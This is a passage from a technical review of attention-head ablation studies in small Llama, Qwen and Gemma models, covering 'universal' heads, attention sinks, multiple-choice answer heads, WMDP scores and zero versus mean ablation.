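| BoolQ | −0.5 ± 0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.8 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU | −0.2 ± 0.4 |

Scores on the four general tests fell by an average of 1.1 points. Removing the five mathematics heads from the same model lowered that average by 1.0 point and the GSM8K score by 40.6 points. The choice of heads therefore had a large effect on mathematics and almost none on the general scores, which is the study's best evidence that the chosen heads are specific to their task. It also suggests that removing any five heads from this model lowers its general scores by about a point.

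Removing random heads could give a different baseline in a small model. Five heads make up 0.5% of the heads in the 8B Llama and 1.0% in the 1B. Llama-3.2-1B has two heads whose individual removal lowers the general average by more than 23 points, and about one in fifty random sets of five would include at least one of them. A control with only a few random sets would probably miss both and show little damage.

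### Universal heads

Those two heads are L1H29 and L1H31. Bair and colleagues used the name "universal heads" for heads that kept turning up in searches for unrelated skills. All three Llamas and the two larger Qwens have them, always in the first or second layer. The next table lists the universal head whose removal does the most damage in each model. The last column divides the loss by the intact model's margin above chance, taking chance as 31.25%, the average across the four tests.

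| Model | Head | Intact general average | Cost | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | L1H31 | 53.6 | 23.8 | 107% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L1H23 | 63.9 | 32.6 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L1H29 | 71.7 | 37.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L0H3 | 73.3 | 5.1 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | L0H27 | 78.5 | 1.9 | 4% |

Both Llama models end up no better than chance, although the 3B looks more fragile than the 1B because it loses more points. The 1B loses more than its whole margin over chance because its BoolQ accuracy falls to 42.1%, below the 50% floor. Always answering no would score about 38%, so the damaged model probably answers no most of the time.

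Llama and Qwen do differ on these tests, but removing the worst heads from the two larger Qwen models still does substantial damage. Removing L0H3 from Qwen2.5-7B lowers its score by 40.5 points on mathematics and 43.5 on programming. Most of that damage does not show up on the four general tests, which only require the model to rank given options.

Bair and colleagues report no universal head in Qwen2.5-3B. Their searches for mathematics and programming heads removed each of the model's heads at least four times on average, so a head that ruined both skills should have stood out. The searches could have missed a head that lowered only HellaSwag or BoolQ scores, because they tested the models on the four skills and not on the general benchmarks.

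"Universal" is also a loose description. L0H23 in Llama-3.2-3B costs 37.6 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 on MMLU. Removing L0H31 from Llama-3.2-1B takes its MBPP score from 32.2 to zero but raises its MMLU score by 0.4. Even L1H29, which reduces the 1B model to guessing on MMLU, leaves its rhyming score 0.9 points higher than before. The heads that do have broad effects share the general tests' average with others whose damage is concentrated in one or two of them. (Small Llamas have another kind of damaging head, which ruins MMLU and WMDP but spares HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge.)

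Removing L1H29 from Llama 3.1 8B disrupted its written answers to both math and programming problems, unlike the loss of a single skill. On GSM8K, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On MBPP, it returned the same prime-testing function for every problem, and on HumanEval it printed strings of backticks. Bair and colleagues describe such outputs only for the 8B model, but the 1B model's scores are consistent with a similar collapse, since removing L1H29 reduced both of its programming scores to zero.

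### Do universal heads support attention to the first token?

Attention sinks are one possible explanation. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, called an attention sink, where it does no harm. L0H31 in Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens every text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that this head may help create the sink that later heads use.

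The location is consistent with *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traced how the sink forms in several models, including the 1B and 3B Llamas. In Llama-3.2-1B, about 90% of heads put more than 0.3 of their attention on the first position. Deleting the opening marker lowered that figure to 79%, but only the first two layers changed much. From the third layer on, the figure was 90.9% without the marker and 91.5% with it, so the first two layers can build a sink from whatever token comes first.

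According to Peng and colleagues, they do so because the first position can attend only to itself. Every later position averages the values of different tokens, which partly cancel out, so the first position receives a larger and more consistent attention output. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, with the marker deleted, that output has a length of 1.04 at position 0 and 0.87 at position 64. The feed-forward networks of the first two layers amplify the difference into a very large vector that always points the same way, which later heads can easily detect. Every universal head in the Llamas is in one of these two layers, so removing one might disrupt the sink and, through it, hundreds of later heads.

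But a head that attends strongly to the first token isn't necessarily important. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each head's effect on MMLU with its attention to the first token. The heads with the strongest first-token attention were mostly the safest to remove. Llama's early layers were a partial exception, since heads there attended strongly to the first token but removing one occasionally lowered accuracy.

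These findings are compatible if a few early heads help to build the sink and many later ones merely use it. But there is little evidence that the early heads help to build it. The only universal head with a published attention pattern is L0H31 in the 8B model, and removing it does the least damage of that model's three. Its removal lowers the general average by 13.2 points, compared with 37.9 for L1H29. A direct test would be to remove L1H29 and check whether later heads still attend to the first token. Replacing its output with an average instead of zeros would also help, since Bair and colleagues compared the two methods only for mathematics heads.

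Sok and colleagues' results are also a reason to be cautious about calling heads redundant based on multiple-choice scores. They pruned the heads that attend most to the first token in Qwen3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5% and sparing the first and last layers. The model's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9 to 64.3, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.1 to 31.7.

### Filtered results and unstable head lists

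Bair and colleagues removed universal heads from their search results before they measured the general losses of around 1 point. This suited their aim of finding heads that serve one skill, but it means the small loss is partly a result of the selection. The search itself measures only the target skill, and in Llama-3.2-1B, removing L1H29 lowers the GSM8K score by 31.2 points, more than removing all five mathematics heads together. Someone who ran the search on this model and removed the top-ranked heads could well reduce it to guessing. The figure of 1.0 applies when an engineer also tests the removal of each candidate head on unrelated tasks and leaves in place those whose removal does broad damage.

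It is also uncertain which heads these are. Bair and colleagues compared two searches on GSM8K with the 8B Llama. They treated the top-ranked heads from the one-at-a-time search as the correct answer and counted how many of them the random-set search recovered.

| Runs | Share of top 2 found | Share of top 5 found | Share of top 10 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 200 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
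| 300 | 67% | 53% | 27% |

Bair and colleagues attribute the low overlap to sparsity. They argue that only two heads matter much for this skill, so the rest of the list is filled by heads with small effects, whose ranking noise can easily change. If so, a typical set of five contains one or two important heads and several that are close to random choices, which would also explain why removing it lowers general benchmark scores about as much as removing five random heads. The tables therefore show the losses the procedure tends to produce, but they don't show that a particular list of five heads is safe to remove. The small models also have no recall test.

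Anyone reusing the published lists should test them first. The five programming heads listed for Llama-3.2-3B include L0H16, and Bair and colleagues report that removing L0H16 alone lowers MMLU by 35.9 points. Yet the programming removals in this model lowered MMLU by only 1.0 point on average, so the listed heads can't be the ones removed to get that figure. The WMDP lists for the same model include heads in layers 29 and 31, although its last layer is 27. These lists are identical to those for the 8B model, which suggests a copying error.

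Removing heads found by a more thorough search also lowers scores somewhat more. On the 8B Llama, removing the five heads found with 100 runs lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and the general average by 1.0. With 300 runs, the drops were 52.4 and 1.6 points.

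## Single heads on which multiple-choice scores depend

A model can fall to 25% on a four-option test for two reasons. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Perth and D. Hobart. The model may no longer connect Australia with Canberra. Or it may still answer "Canberra" to an open question but fail to match "Canberra" to the letter B. An MMLU score doesn't show which has happened, because the scoring program normally compares only the probabilities of the four letters.

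### One head, four scores at chance

The ambiguity arose when Bair and colleagues used WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to search separately for the heads on which biology, chemistry and cybersecurity scores depend, excluding universal heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, all three searches found the same head, L0H22. In Llama-3.2-3B, two heads have this effect, and removing either one is enough to produce it.

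| Model and removed head | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber | Average of HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, intact | 45.9 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 36.4 | 56.1 |
| without L0H22 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, intact | 60.4 | 64.5 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 65.1 |
| without L0H14 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 62.9 |
| without L0H16 | 24.5 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 64.7 |

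Scores on MMLU and all three parts of WMDP end up within 3 points of guessing, while the average of the other three tests hardly moves. The largest loss among those three is 5.4 points, on BoolQ after the removal of L0H14. The profanity score, which is based on only 12 prompts, changes more, falling by 14.8 points without L0H22 and rising by 39.8 without L0H14. GSM8K accuracy changes by at most 1.3 points in any of the three cases, so the models can still read a mathematics problem and write out several steps of working.

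Some of the collapsed scores are lower than random guessing would plausibly produce. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, a random guesser would score 23.7% or less fewer than once in a thousand attempts. A model that chose the same letter for most questions could easily score that low if the right answers weren't evenly distributed among the letters. Bair and colleagues don't report which letters the ablated models chose.

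### Why this is a poor way to remove hazardous knowledge

Zeroing one of 512 heads lowered the 1B model's WMDP score on hazardous biology from 56.5 to 26.0 and left its reading and mathematics scores almost unchanged. Judged by the WMDP scores alone, removing the head looks like an easy safety measure.

But the same edit also lowers MMLU accuracy to chance, and MMLU covers law, history and elementary mathematics as well as biology. The edit therefore isn't specific to hazardous material, and it may not remove any. If the model has only lost the ability to name the right letter, it still has the knowledge, and a person looking for it would ask in ordinary words. A developer who relied on the WMDP score could release a model that seems safe but still answers the same questions when they come without options.

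Bair and colleagues found no comparable head in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, although they tried several search methods, including removing heads one at a time. Removing the five heads identified by their random-set search lowered the biology score by 0.5 points, chemistry by 3.2 and cybersecurity by 2.6. They suggest that heads for specific kinds of knowledge may emerge only in larger models, but losses this small are weak support for that. They report WMDP searches only for Llama models, so it is unknown whether small Qwen models have multiple-choice heads.

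### Letters and answer texts

Bair and colleagues call these heads "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads and suggest that they handle this question format rather than a particular subject. The ARC-Challenge results are hard to reconcile with that reading, because ARC-Challenge is also a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yet the 3B model scores 46.4 intact and 46.8 without either head.

The scoring probably explains this. In the standard test software, only MMLU and WMDP require the model to match an answer to a letter. Bair and colleagues used this software but don't say how each test was scored. Their ARC-Challenge baseline of 46.4 is consistent with scoring the text of the answers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports 45.5 for the same 3B model with that method and 76.8 in a conversational version of the test.

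A loss of specialised knowledge probably doesn't explain why the 3B model's scores collapsed on MMLU and WMDP but not on ARC-Challenge. MMLU and WMDP do test more specialised facts, but MMLU also includes elementary mathematics and high-school biology. Its average of 24% over 57 subjects is about what guessing would give, so the model is unlikely to have kept high scores on the easier ones. For that explanation to hold, the model would have to have lost high-school biology without losing any of the school science in ARC-Challenge.

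The 8B model supplies the reverse case. Without L1H31, one of its universal heads, its scores split along the same line.

| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | WMDP biology | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 68.0 | 72.5 | 55.2 | 79.3 |
| Without L1H31 | 67.8 | 72.6 | 22.4 | 31.5 |

With L1H31 removed, the model scores 68% on MMLU, which it could hardly do without knowledge of school science. The head apparently matters for judging or producing longer stretches of text but not for choosing a letter. Together with the small-model results, this makes it likely that tests scored by letter and tests scored by text depend on partly different heads, whatever the subject.

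L0H22, L0H14 and L0H16 do not necessarily choose the letter themselves. They are in the first layer, where each position's vector contains only its own token, so they have no processed options to compare. They could pass on something simple that later heads need, such as which letter precedes an option's text, but this is a guess because there is no published attention pattern for any of the three.

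### Gathering and aggregating

Heads that do seem to choose the letter are in the middle layers. Bick and colleagues studied them to find out why recurrent models, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, do badly on MMLU compared with transformers. Their account extends work by Lieberum and colleagues on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, it involves two heads:

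1. L16H22 is a gather head. At the line break that ends each option, it attends to the letter and words of that option, so that the line break's vector comes to hold a summary of the whole option.
2. L17H24 is an aggregate head. At the final position, after "Answer:", it attends to the four line breaks, gives the most weight to the one that ends the right option, and copies that summary to the place where the model predicts its answer.

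To isolate the pair, Bick and colleagues built a reduced model by deleting layers from the 8B model one at a time, starting with the last. Scores on text-scored tests declined steadily, while MMLU stayed stable until removing one particular layer made it drop sharply. They kept the layers up to and including that one, 18 of the original 32, with about 4 billion parameters (not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back). The reduced model is the size of a small language model but was not trained as one.

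They then removed every head in the last two layers except L16H22 and L17H24, and tested removing those as well. The right-hand column averages ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Winogrande, all scored by answer text.

| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Six text-scored tests |
|---|---|---|
| L16H22 and L17H24 | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| L17H24 only | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| L16H22 only | 25.6 | 39.2 |
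| Neither | 25.6 | 39.2 |

Each head is useless without the other, as expected of two steps in one process. Bick and colleagues also let the gather head attend only within each option and the aggregate head attend only to the ends of options. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so this pattern of attention is enough for the task.

The right-hand column is much weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing would score about 25% on four of the six tests and about 50% on the other two, for an average of about 33%, while the intact 8B model averages 68.5%. The reduced model had already lost about five sixths of this margin over guessing before the experimenters removed L16H22 or L17H24, so removing either head could do little to shrink it further.

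Bick and colleagues go too far in also concluding that MMLU mostly measures retrieval, on the grounds that the reduced model does well on it and badly on tests of knowledge. A model that matched answers to letters perfectly but knew nothing would score 25% on MMLU, and the reduced model scores 66%. It must still hold a good deal of knowledge that the text-scored tests miss, perhaps because the 14 deleted layers are needed to turn an internal choice into sensible probabilities for whole phrases. This suggests that text-scored tests, like letter-scored ones, can understate knowledge.

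### Why one head was enough

Tests on the reduced model overstate how much depends on a single head, because the experimenters had already deleted the heads that might have compensated for its loss. L17H27 is probably one of those deleted heads. In another experiment, Bick and colleagues replaced the 8B model's attention layers with recurrent layers trained to imitate them, and the resulting model scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring L17H24 alone raised the score to 44%, and adding L17H27 raised it to 50%.

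Removing one head does less damage to the 8B model when all its layers and other heads are in place. Bick and colleagues gave the model a list of 20 words, each paired with a number, and asked for one word's number. This task needs no stored knowledge. Accuracy was 85.6% with the model intact, 76% without L16H22 and 62% without L17H24. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), which examines how models tie words to what they refer to, found a similar asymmetry. Zeroing aggregate heads made the model's predictions clearly worse than zeroing random heads did, but zeroing gather heads had no such effect.

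In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found the same resilience on WMDP itself. They measured how much each head of Llama 3.1 8B adds directly to the logits of A, B, C and D, and removed the ten that add the most. On questions that the model normally gets right, the probability of the correct letter fell only from about 0.77 to 0.65, with little difference between zero and mean ablation. Removing ten random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. Qwen3-8B, another larger model, was affected even less by the equivalent removal.

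Removing selected heads isn't always so clearly worse than removing random ones. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) zeroed heads that select an option and copy it, in Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell substantially, but in some cases removing the same number of random heads lowered it at least as much.

### The same questions in two formats

The most useful results for small models come from Llama-3.2-3B with all its layers in place. Bick and colleagues ranked its 672 heads by how much removing each one hurt performance on the word-and-number task, then removed the top 10, 20 and 30. They tested the model on ARC-Challenge in two formats, one of which scores the answer texts. The other is conversational and, in the standard test software, lists the four options and has the model write the letter of the best one.

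| Heads removed from Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge, conversational | ARC-Challenge, answer texts | Six text-scored tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3 | 76.8 | 45.5 | 60.5 |
| 10 | 53.1 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 59.4 |
| 20 | 32.2 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 58.7 |
| 30 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 58.0 |

Removing 30 heads lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 33.6 points in the conversational format and by 3.6 points with answer texts, or about 65% and 18% of the margin over guessing. The questions are the same, so subject and difficulty can't explain the gap between the two columns. The average of the six text-scored tests also starts far above the guessing level this time, so its small decline shows that the model kept most of what those tests measure.

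Bick and colleagues report no random-head control here, and removing 4.5% of a model's heads might do some general damage. But such damage should have shown up in the text-scored columns too.

These heads affect more than multiple-choice scores. Removing 30 of them lowered GSM8K accuracy from 28.7 to 5.6, whereas removing L0H14 or L0H16 barely affected that test. The two studies have therefore probably found different parts of the model. Neither L0H14 nor L0H16 is among the 50 heads that Bick and colleagues list as most important for the word-and-number task in the 3B model. Their table calls for caution, though, because its list for the 8B model omits L17H24 and contains no head numbered above 23, although the model has 32 heads per layer.

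In a similar test on a larger model, Bick and colleagues switched off nine attention heads at the last token only. The model, Zamba2-7B, mixes attention layers with recurrent ones. Its MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9, while its text-scored average stayed at 70. This contrast is less convincing than it appears, because switching off heads at the last token alone has little effect on text-scored tests, whatever the heads do.

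### Choosing an option before choosing a letter

The format reading holds only if a model can settle on an answer separately from naming its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested this in Llama-3.2-3B and the larger Qwen3-8B without removing any heads. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the residual stream, to identify the winning option in ARC-Easy questions. They then reassigned the letters at random but kept the option texts in their original order, so the third option might be labelled A.

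At the line break after the last option, probes on the middle layers could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes on the late layers could identify the letter but no longer the position. The model seems to pick an option first and attach a letter to it later. Damage to the second step alone would reduce MMLU scores to chance without changing which option the model picks.

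Wong and colleagues also took the part of the residual stream that the probes read and replaced it with its value from a different prompt. This had a negligible effect on the model's answer at the last option but a strong effect at the final token. The probes can read the early signal from the first step, but the later step may not use it.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

Several tests could show what Llama-3.2-1B and 3B lose along with their multiple-choice heads.

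| Test of the ablated model | Expected if it lost knowledge | Expected if it lost answer selection | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and WMDP scored by answer text | Large loss | Little loss | ARC-Challenge in two formats, Llama-3.2-3B, other heads |
| Free-form answers to the same questions | Mostly wrong | As good as before | None |
| Lettered questions that contain their own answer | Nearly all right | Chance | Intact models only |
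| Reordered options | Choice may follow the text | Choice follows the letter or position | Reassigned letters, intact models only |
| Probe for the winning option | Fails | Succeeds | Intact models only |

Text scoring is the easiest because it needs no new questions. The tester has to run the intact model in the same format first, since its text-scored accuracy may be well below its letter-scored accuracy, as it is on ARC-Challenge. Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", also make no sense without their options. Epifantsev and colleagues had to reword 830 of WMDP's 3,668 questions to turn it into an open-ended test.

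Their rewritten set is public and would suit the free-form test, which comes closest to the situation that matters for safety. They used it to study when models refuse to answer, so a tester would still need a way to grade the answers. The tester would also have to count refusals separately, because a model that declines a question may still know the answer.

For the third test, Wong and colleagues provide 100 questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?", each followed by four lettered colours. The questions require no stored facts, so a model that fails has lost the ability to find the answer in the text or to name its letter. This test would be the quickest check on L0H22.

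Reordering the options can clearly show a gap in knowledge, but not a loss of answer selection. If the model keeps choosing the same wrong text wherever it appears in the list, it can still match a text to a letter, so the fault is in its knowledge. If it keeps choosing the same letter, it may have lost answer selection, or it may lack the relevant knowledge and default to that letter, since even intact models choose some letters more often than others.

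The probe test has the same weakness. If a probe could still identify the right option after L0H14 was removed, the model's choice would have survived. But a failure could mean either that the knowledge was gone or that removing a first-layer head had shifted every later vector enough to confuse a probe trained on the intact model.

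## The same removal in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models

Bair and colleagues compared Llama with Qwen but did not test Gemma. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) covers all three, using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zeroing five heads, chosen by the same rule in each model, lowered accuracy by 20 points in Llama, 4.9 in Gemma and 0 in Qwen. However, the test covers one narrow skill, and Llama becomes the least affected model when the heads' outputs are replaced with averages instead of zeros.

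### A test of reading out a number

Liu began the model's reply to each GSM8K problem with a correct worked solution and the four hash signs that precede the final answer in this dataset. The model, which would usually write out its own working, wrote only the number. The solution already contains that number, so the model just has to find it and repeat it.

This test measures arithmetic readout rather than general knowledge, and it requires hardly any arithmetic. Liu took problems that the models could solve unaided and changed every number in the working except the right answer. Qwen still scored 100% and Llama 99.1%. When Liu instead kept the rest of the working correct and replaced every occurrence of the answer with a wrong number, Qwen scored 7.6% and Llama 8.4%, because both nearly always copied the wrong number.

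Gemma scored only 60.4% with the solution unaltered. On 196 problems where it gave a usable answer, it copied a wrong number added at the end in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 87% to 95% for Llama and Qwen. The three models therefore don't solve this task in quite the same way, and the heads involved may have different functions.

Liu did not run MMLU, HellaSwag, BoolQ or ARC-Challenge on the ablated models, so the losses below do not measure performance on general benchmarks. Some of the removed heads probably matter for other tasks, however. Of the 20 top-ranked heads in Gemma, 7 were also among its 20 strongest induction heads, compared with about 2 expected by chance. In Llama, the overlap was 5 of 20, compared with about 1 expected by chance.

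### Zeroing five heads

The procedure has four steps.

1. On 100 problems, measure how much attention each head pays to the right answer in the worked solution, at the last token before the model writes its own.
2. Take the five heads that pay it the most attention.
3. Zero their outputs and test the model on other problems.
4. Repeat the test with five random heads.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
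|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 100 | 165 | 100 |
| Intact accuracy | 99.0 | 69.7 | 100 |
| Without the top five heads | 79.0 | 64.8 | 100 |
| Without five random heads | 99.0 | 70.9 | 100 |
| Largest loss from one head | 0 | 19.4 (L14H4) | 0 |

The evidence is strongest for Llama's drop in accuracy. Its score after the removal was 79%, and even with only 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 86% is well below the intact score. Liu also compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of heads and reports p < 0.001, so the choice of heads mattered.

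Removing any single head from Llama had no measurable effect, but removing five together lowered its score by 20 points. This interaction of about +20 points, unlike the negative interactions in Quirke's sets of five, suggests that these heads can compensate for one another. Of the model's 21 wrong answers after the removal, none was a verbatim copy and 14 were two or three times the right number. Liu concludes that the removal damaged copying rather than arithmetic in general, although doubled answers give little reason to think the model's arithmetic was intact.

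If the 1,000 random sets had been drawn evenly from the whole model, about 20 would have contained L1H29 or L1H31, universal heads whose removal ruins Llama-3.2-1B's performance on general tests. But the reported p-value implies that no random set did as much damage as the top five. Either the draw, which was stratified by layer, left out the second layer, or the model can still copy a number without L1H29 or L1H31.

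Gemma's figures are less reliable. Its loss of 4.9 points is a net loss of 8 questions out of 165, and the paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction. If eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would rarely produce the result (p = 0.008). If 14 went from right to wrong and 6 went the other way, chance could easily produce it (p = 0.12). The paper also gives conflicting figures for the intact model on unaltered solutions, with 60.4% in one table and 99.7% in another for the same measure.

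Zeroing L14H4 alone did four times as much damage as zeroing the top five heads in the attention ranking together (L18H6, L16H6, L17H4, L17H3 and L16H4). The top five therefore don't include the head whose removal does the most damage.

### When Qwen collapses

The five heads may still contribute to Qwen's answers, even though it scored 100% after the removal. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right number first, so that number's lead over the alternatives can shrink a lot before accuracy changes. Liu kept zeroing heads in order of rank, using 200 problems.

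| Heads zeroed in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Share of all heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.5 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 96.5 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 98.5 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 93.5 |
| 12 | 3.6% | 89.5 |
| 14 | 4.2% | 85.5 |
| 15 | 4.5% | 67.5 |
| 17 | 5.1% | 56.5 |
| 18 | 5.4% | 46.0 |
| 20 | 6.0% | 22.0 |

Accuracy declines slowly over the first 14 heads removed, drops 18 points with the fifteenth, and keeps falling after that. Amodel's preference for the correct number could weaken steadily and still produce this pattern, if that number stops being the top choice on many problems at once. The fifteenth head might also be especially important, and removing it alone would show whether it is.

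The collapse has no random-head control. Liu compared removing the top five heads in Qwen with removing a single random set of five, but reports no comparison with 15 or 20 random heads on this test. Removing any 6% of a small model's heads might damage it. In a related analysis of solutions with shuffled steps, Liu found that Qwen was fragile under any ablation, and that removing the selected heads was not clearly more harmful than removing random heads from the same layers (p = 0.38).

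### Averages in place of zeros

Mean ablation, which keeps the constant part of each head's output, gives very different losses in these models.

| Heads removed | Loss with zeros | Loss with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, L14H4 alone | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma, top 20 | not reported | 52 |
| Qwen, top 20 | 77.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama | 20 (top five) | 6.5 at most |

Almost all the damage from zeroing head L14H4 comes from losing its constant output. Gemma 2's extra normalisation may make the damage worse by rescaling the output of the layer's other seven heads.

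In Qwen, replacing the outputs of the 20 heads with averages instead of zeros roughly halves the loss but still leaves it at 33.5 points, so together these heads carry information that the readout depends on. Gemma's 52-point loss supports the same conclusion about its top-ranked heads. But in Llama, the largest loss with averages was 6.5 points at any number of heads, so much of the 20-point drop from zeroing five heads may come from the zeros themselves.

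Liu describes zeroing and mean ablation as converging overall, because removing top-ranked heads by either method lowers accuracy in all three models. But the order of the losses differs. Zeroing five heads lowers accuracy most in Llama, then Gemma, then Qwen, while mean ablation lowers it most in Gemma, then Qwen, then Llama. Liu also calls the mean-ablation results exploratory, and they are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

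### Cumulative removal in Qwen3 and other models

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, removed heads cumulatively from Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Only Qwen3 4B is close to the size covered here. The models had to solve GSM8K problems in full, a much broader test than copying a number from a finished solution.

Zhang and colleagues ranked heads by comparing their outputs, not by their attention to the answer. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step while the model solved ten problems, and compared these records for every pair of heads. A head scores high on "composition" if the two heads in its pairs together carry information about the next step that neither carries alone, and high on "preservation" if they carry the same information. The difference between the two scores determines the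 order of removal.

In the Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 3 model, removing composition heads first reduced accuracy faster than starting with random heads or preservation heads. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 4B model may deteriorate more sharply than the 14B model because it has fewer spare heads to compensate. This is plausible, but they don't test it by matching the share of heads removed or the damage from random removal across model sizes.

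They also left the first and last layers intact. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models that Bair and colleagues tested, the universal heads whose removal did the most damage were in the first layer. If Qwen3 is built similarly, even the random removals spared some of the heads most likely to ruin the model when removed. The results also can't be applied to multiple-choice tests, since Sok and colleagues' pruning of Qwen3-4B sharply lowered its GSM8K score but hardly changed its multiple-choice average.

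*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes it harder to call any model family robust. It tested Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on logic problems, using mean ablation to remove 8 to 64 heads at a time. The selected heads retrieve facts from the prompt, pass information on or split the prompt into parts. The control was a random set of heads with none of these roles. In Qwen3, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy well below the control. In Llama 3.1, removing more than 8 heads did little further damage, and Mistral deteriorated sharply whether the heads were selected or random. Qwen2.5-1.5B withstood the loss of five selected heads in Liu's test, but Qwen3 depends on particular heads for these logic problems.

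### Random heads at different sizes

Random removals give some idea of how much spare capacity a model has. The figures below come from different tests, and only the first three rows cover small models.

| Model | Random heads removed | Test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 (1.0%) | Number readout | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 (1.5%) | Number readout | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 (2.4%) | Number readout | +1.2 |
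| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 (0.5%) | GSM8K, written out | −6.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 10% | Six classification tasks | −1.4 |

The last row comes from Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. Their model saw eight labelled examples and then had to label a new text, for instance as positive or negative. Zeroing a random tenth of the heads lowered its average accuracy from 80.6% to 79.1%. Zeroing the tenth that behave most like induction heads lowered it to 2.5%, which is far below the accuracy of guessing among the labels because the model could answer with any word. The random set excluded induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. A random tenth drawn from all heads would include some of both and would probably lower accuracy more.

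Large models also lose accuracy when enough heads are removed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports on a model with 1,920 heads that solved 64.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Removing 128 heads, or 6.7%, made no significant difference, but removing 512 random heads lowered accuracy to 37%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance had collapsed by the time 6.0% of its heads were removed, but those heads were selected and the task was different, so the contrast is only suggestive.

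A single random set can also mislead. In a preliminary test, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed one random early-layer head at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model. Two of the three draws changed the GSM8K score by less than 2 points, and the third lowered it by 45.4. The paper draws no conclusion about the head it was studying, and recommends 10 to 20 random heads in each group of layers as a control. By that standard, one random set each for Gemma and Qwen is far too few.

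### What could explain the differences

The simplest explanation for the differences between models is that the same number of heads is a larger share of Gemma's total than of Qwen's, and of Qwen's than of Llama's. The mean-ablation losses fit this explanation. Twenty heads are 9.6% of Gemma's total, 6.0% of Qwen's and 3.9% of Llama's, and the losses were 52, 33.5 and at most 6.5 points respectively. The zeroing results contradict it, because zeroing five heads gave Llama the largest loss. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the mean-ablation results are a good reason to compare equal shares in future.

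The number of heads per layer could matter separately. One head is an eighth of a layer's heads in Gemma, a twelfth in Qwen and a thirty-second in Llama. The only single head with a large effect was in Gemma, which fits this explanation, but the effect nearly vanished under mean ablation.

Query heads that share keys and values might back each other up. Each set of keys and values serves six query heads in Qwen, four in Llama and two in Gemma, so a head removed from Qwen leaves the most neighbours that can read the same information. This fits Qwen's resistance to losing five heads, but not the larger drop in performance in Llama than in Gemma. In both Llama and Gemma, no two of the top five heads share keys and values, so every removed head left at least one neighbour that uses the same set. Removing all the heads that share a set would test the idea directly.

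Size alone can't explain the results, because Llama, the smallest of the three models, lost the most when five heads were zeroed but the least under mean ablation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of size. It mean-ablates the same shares of heads, from 1% to 20%, in models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and compares them with several random sets at each size. However, it measures how well models learn from context, not how they score on general knowledge tests.

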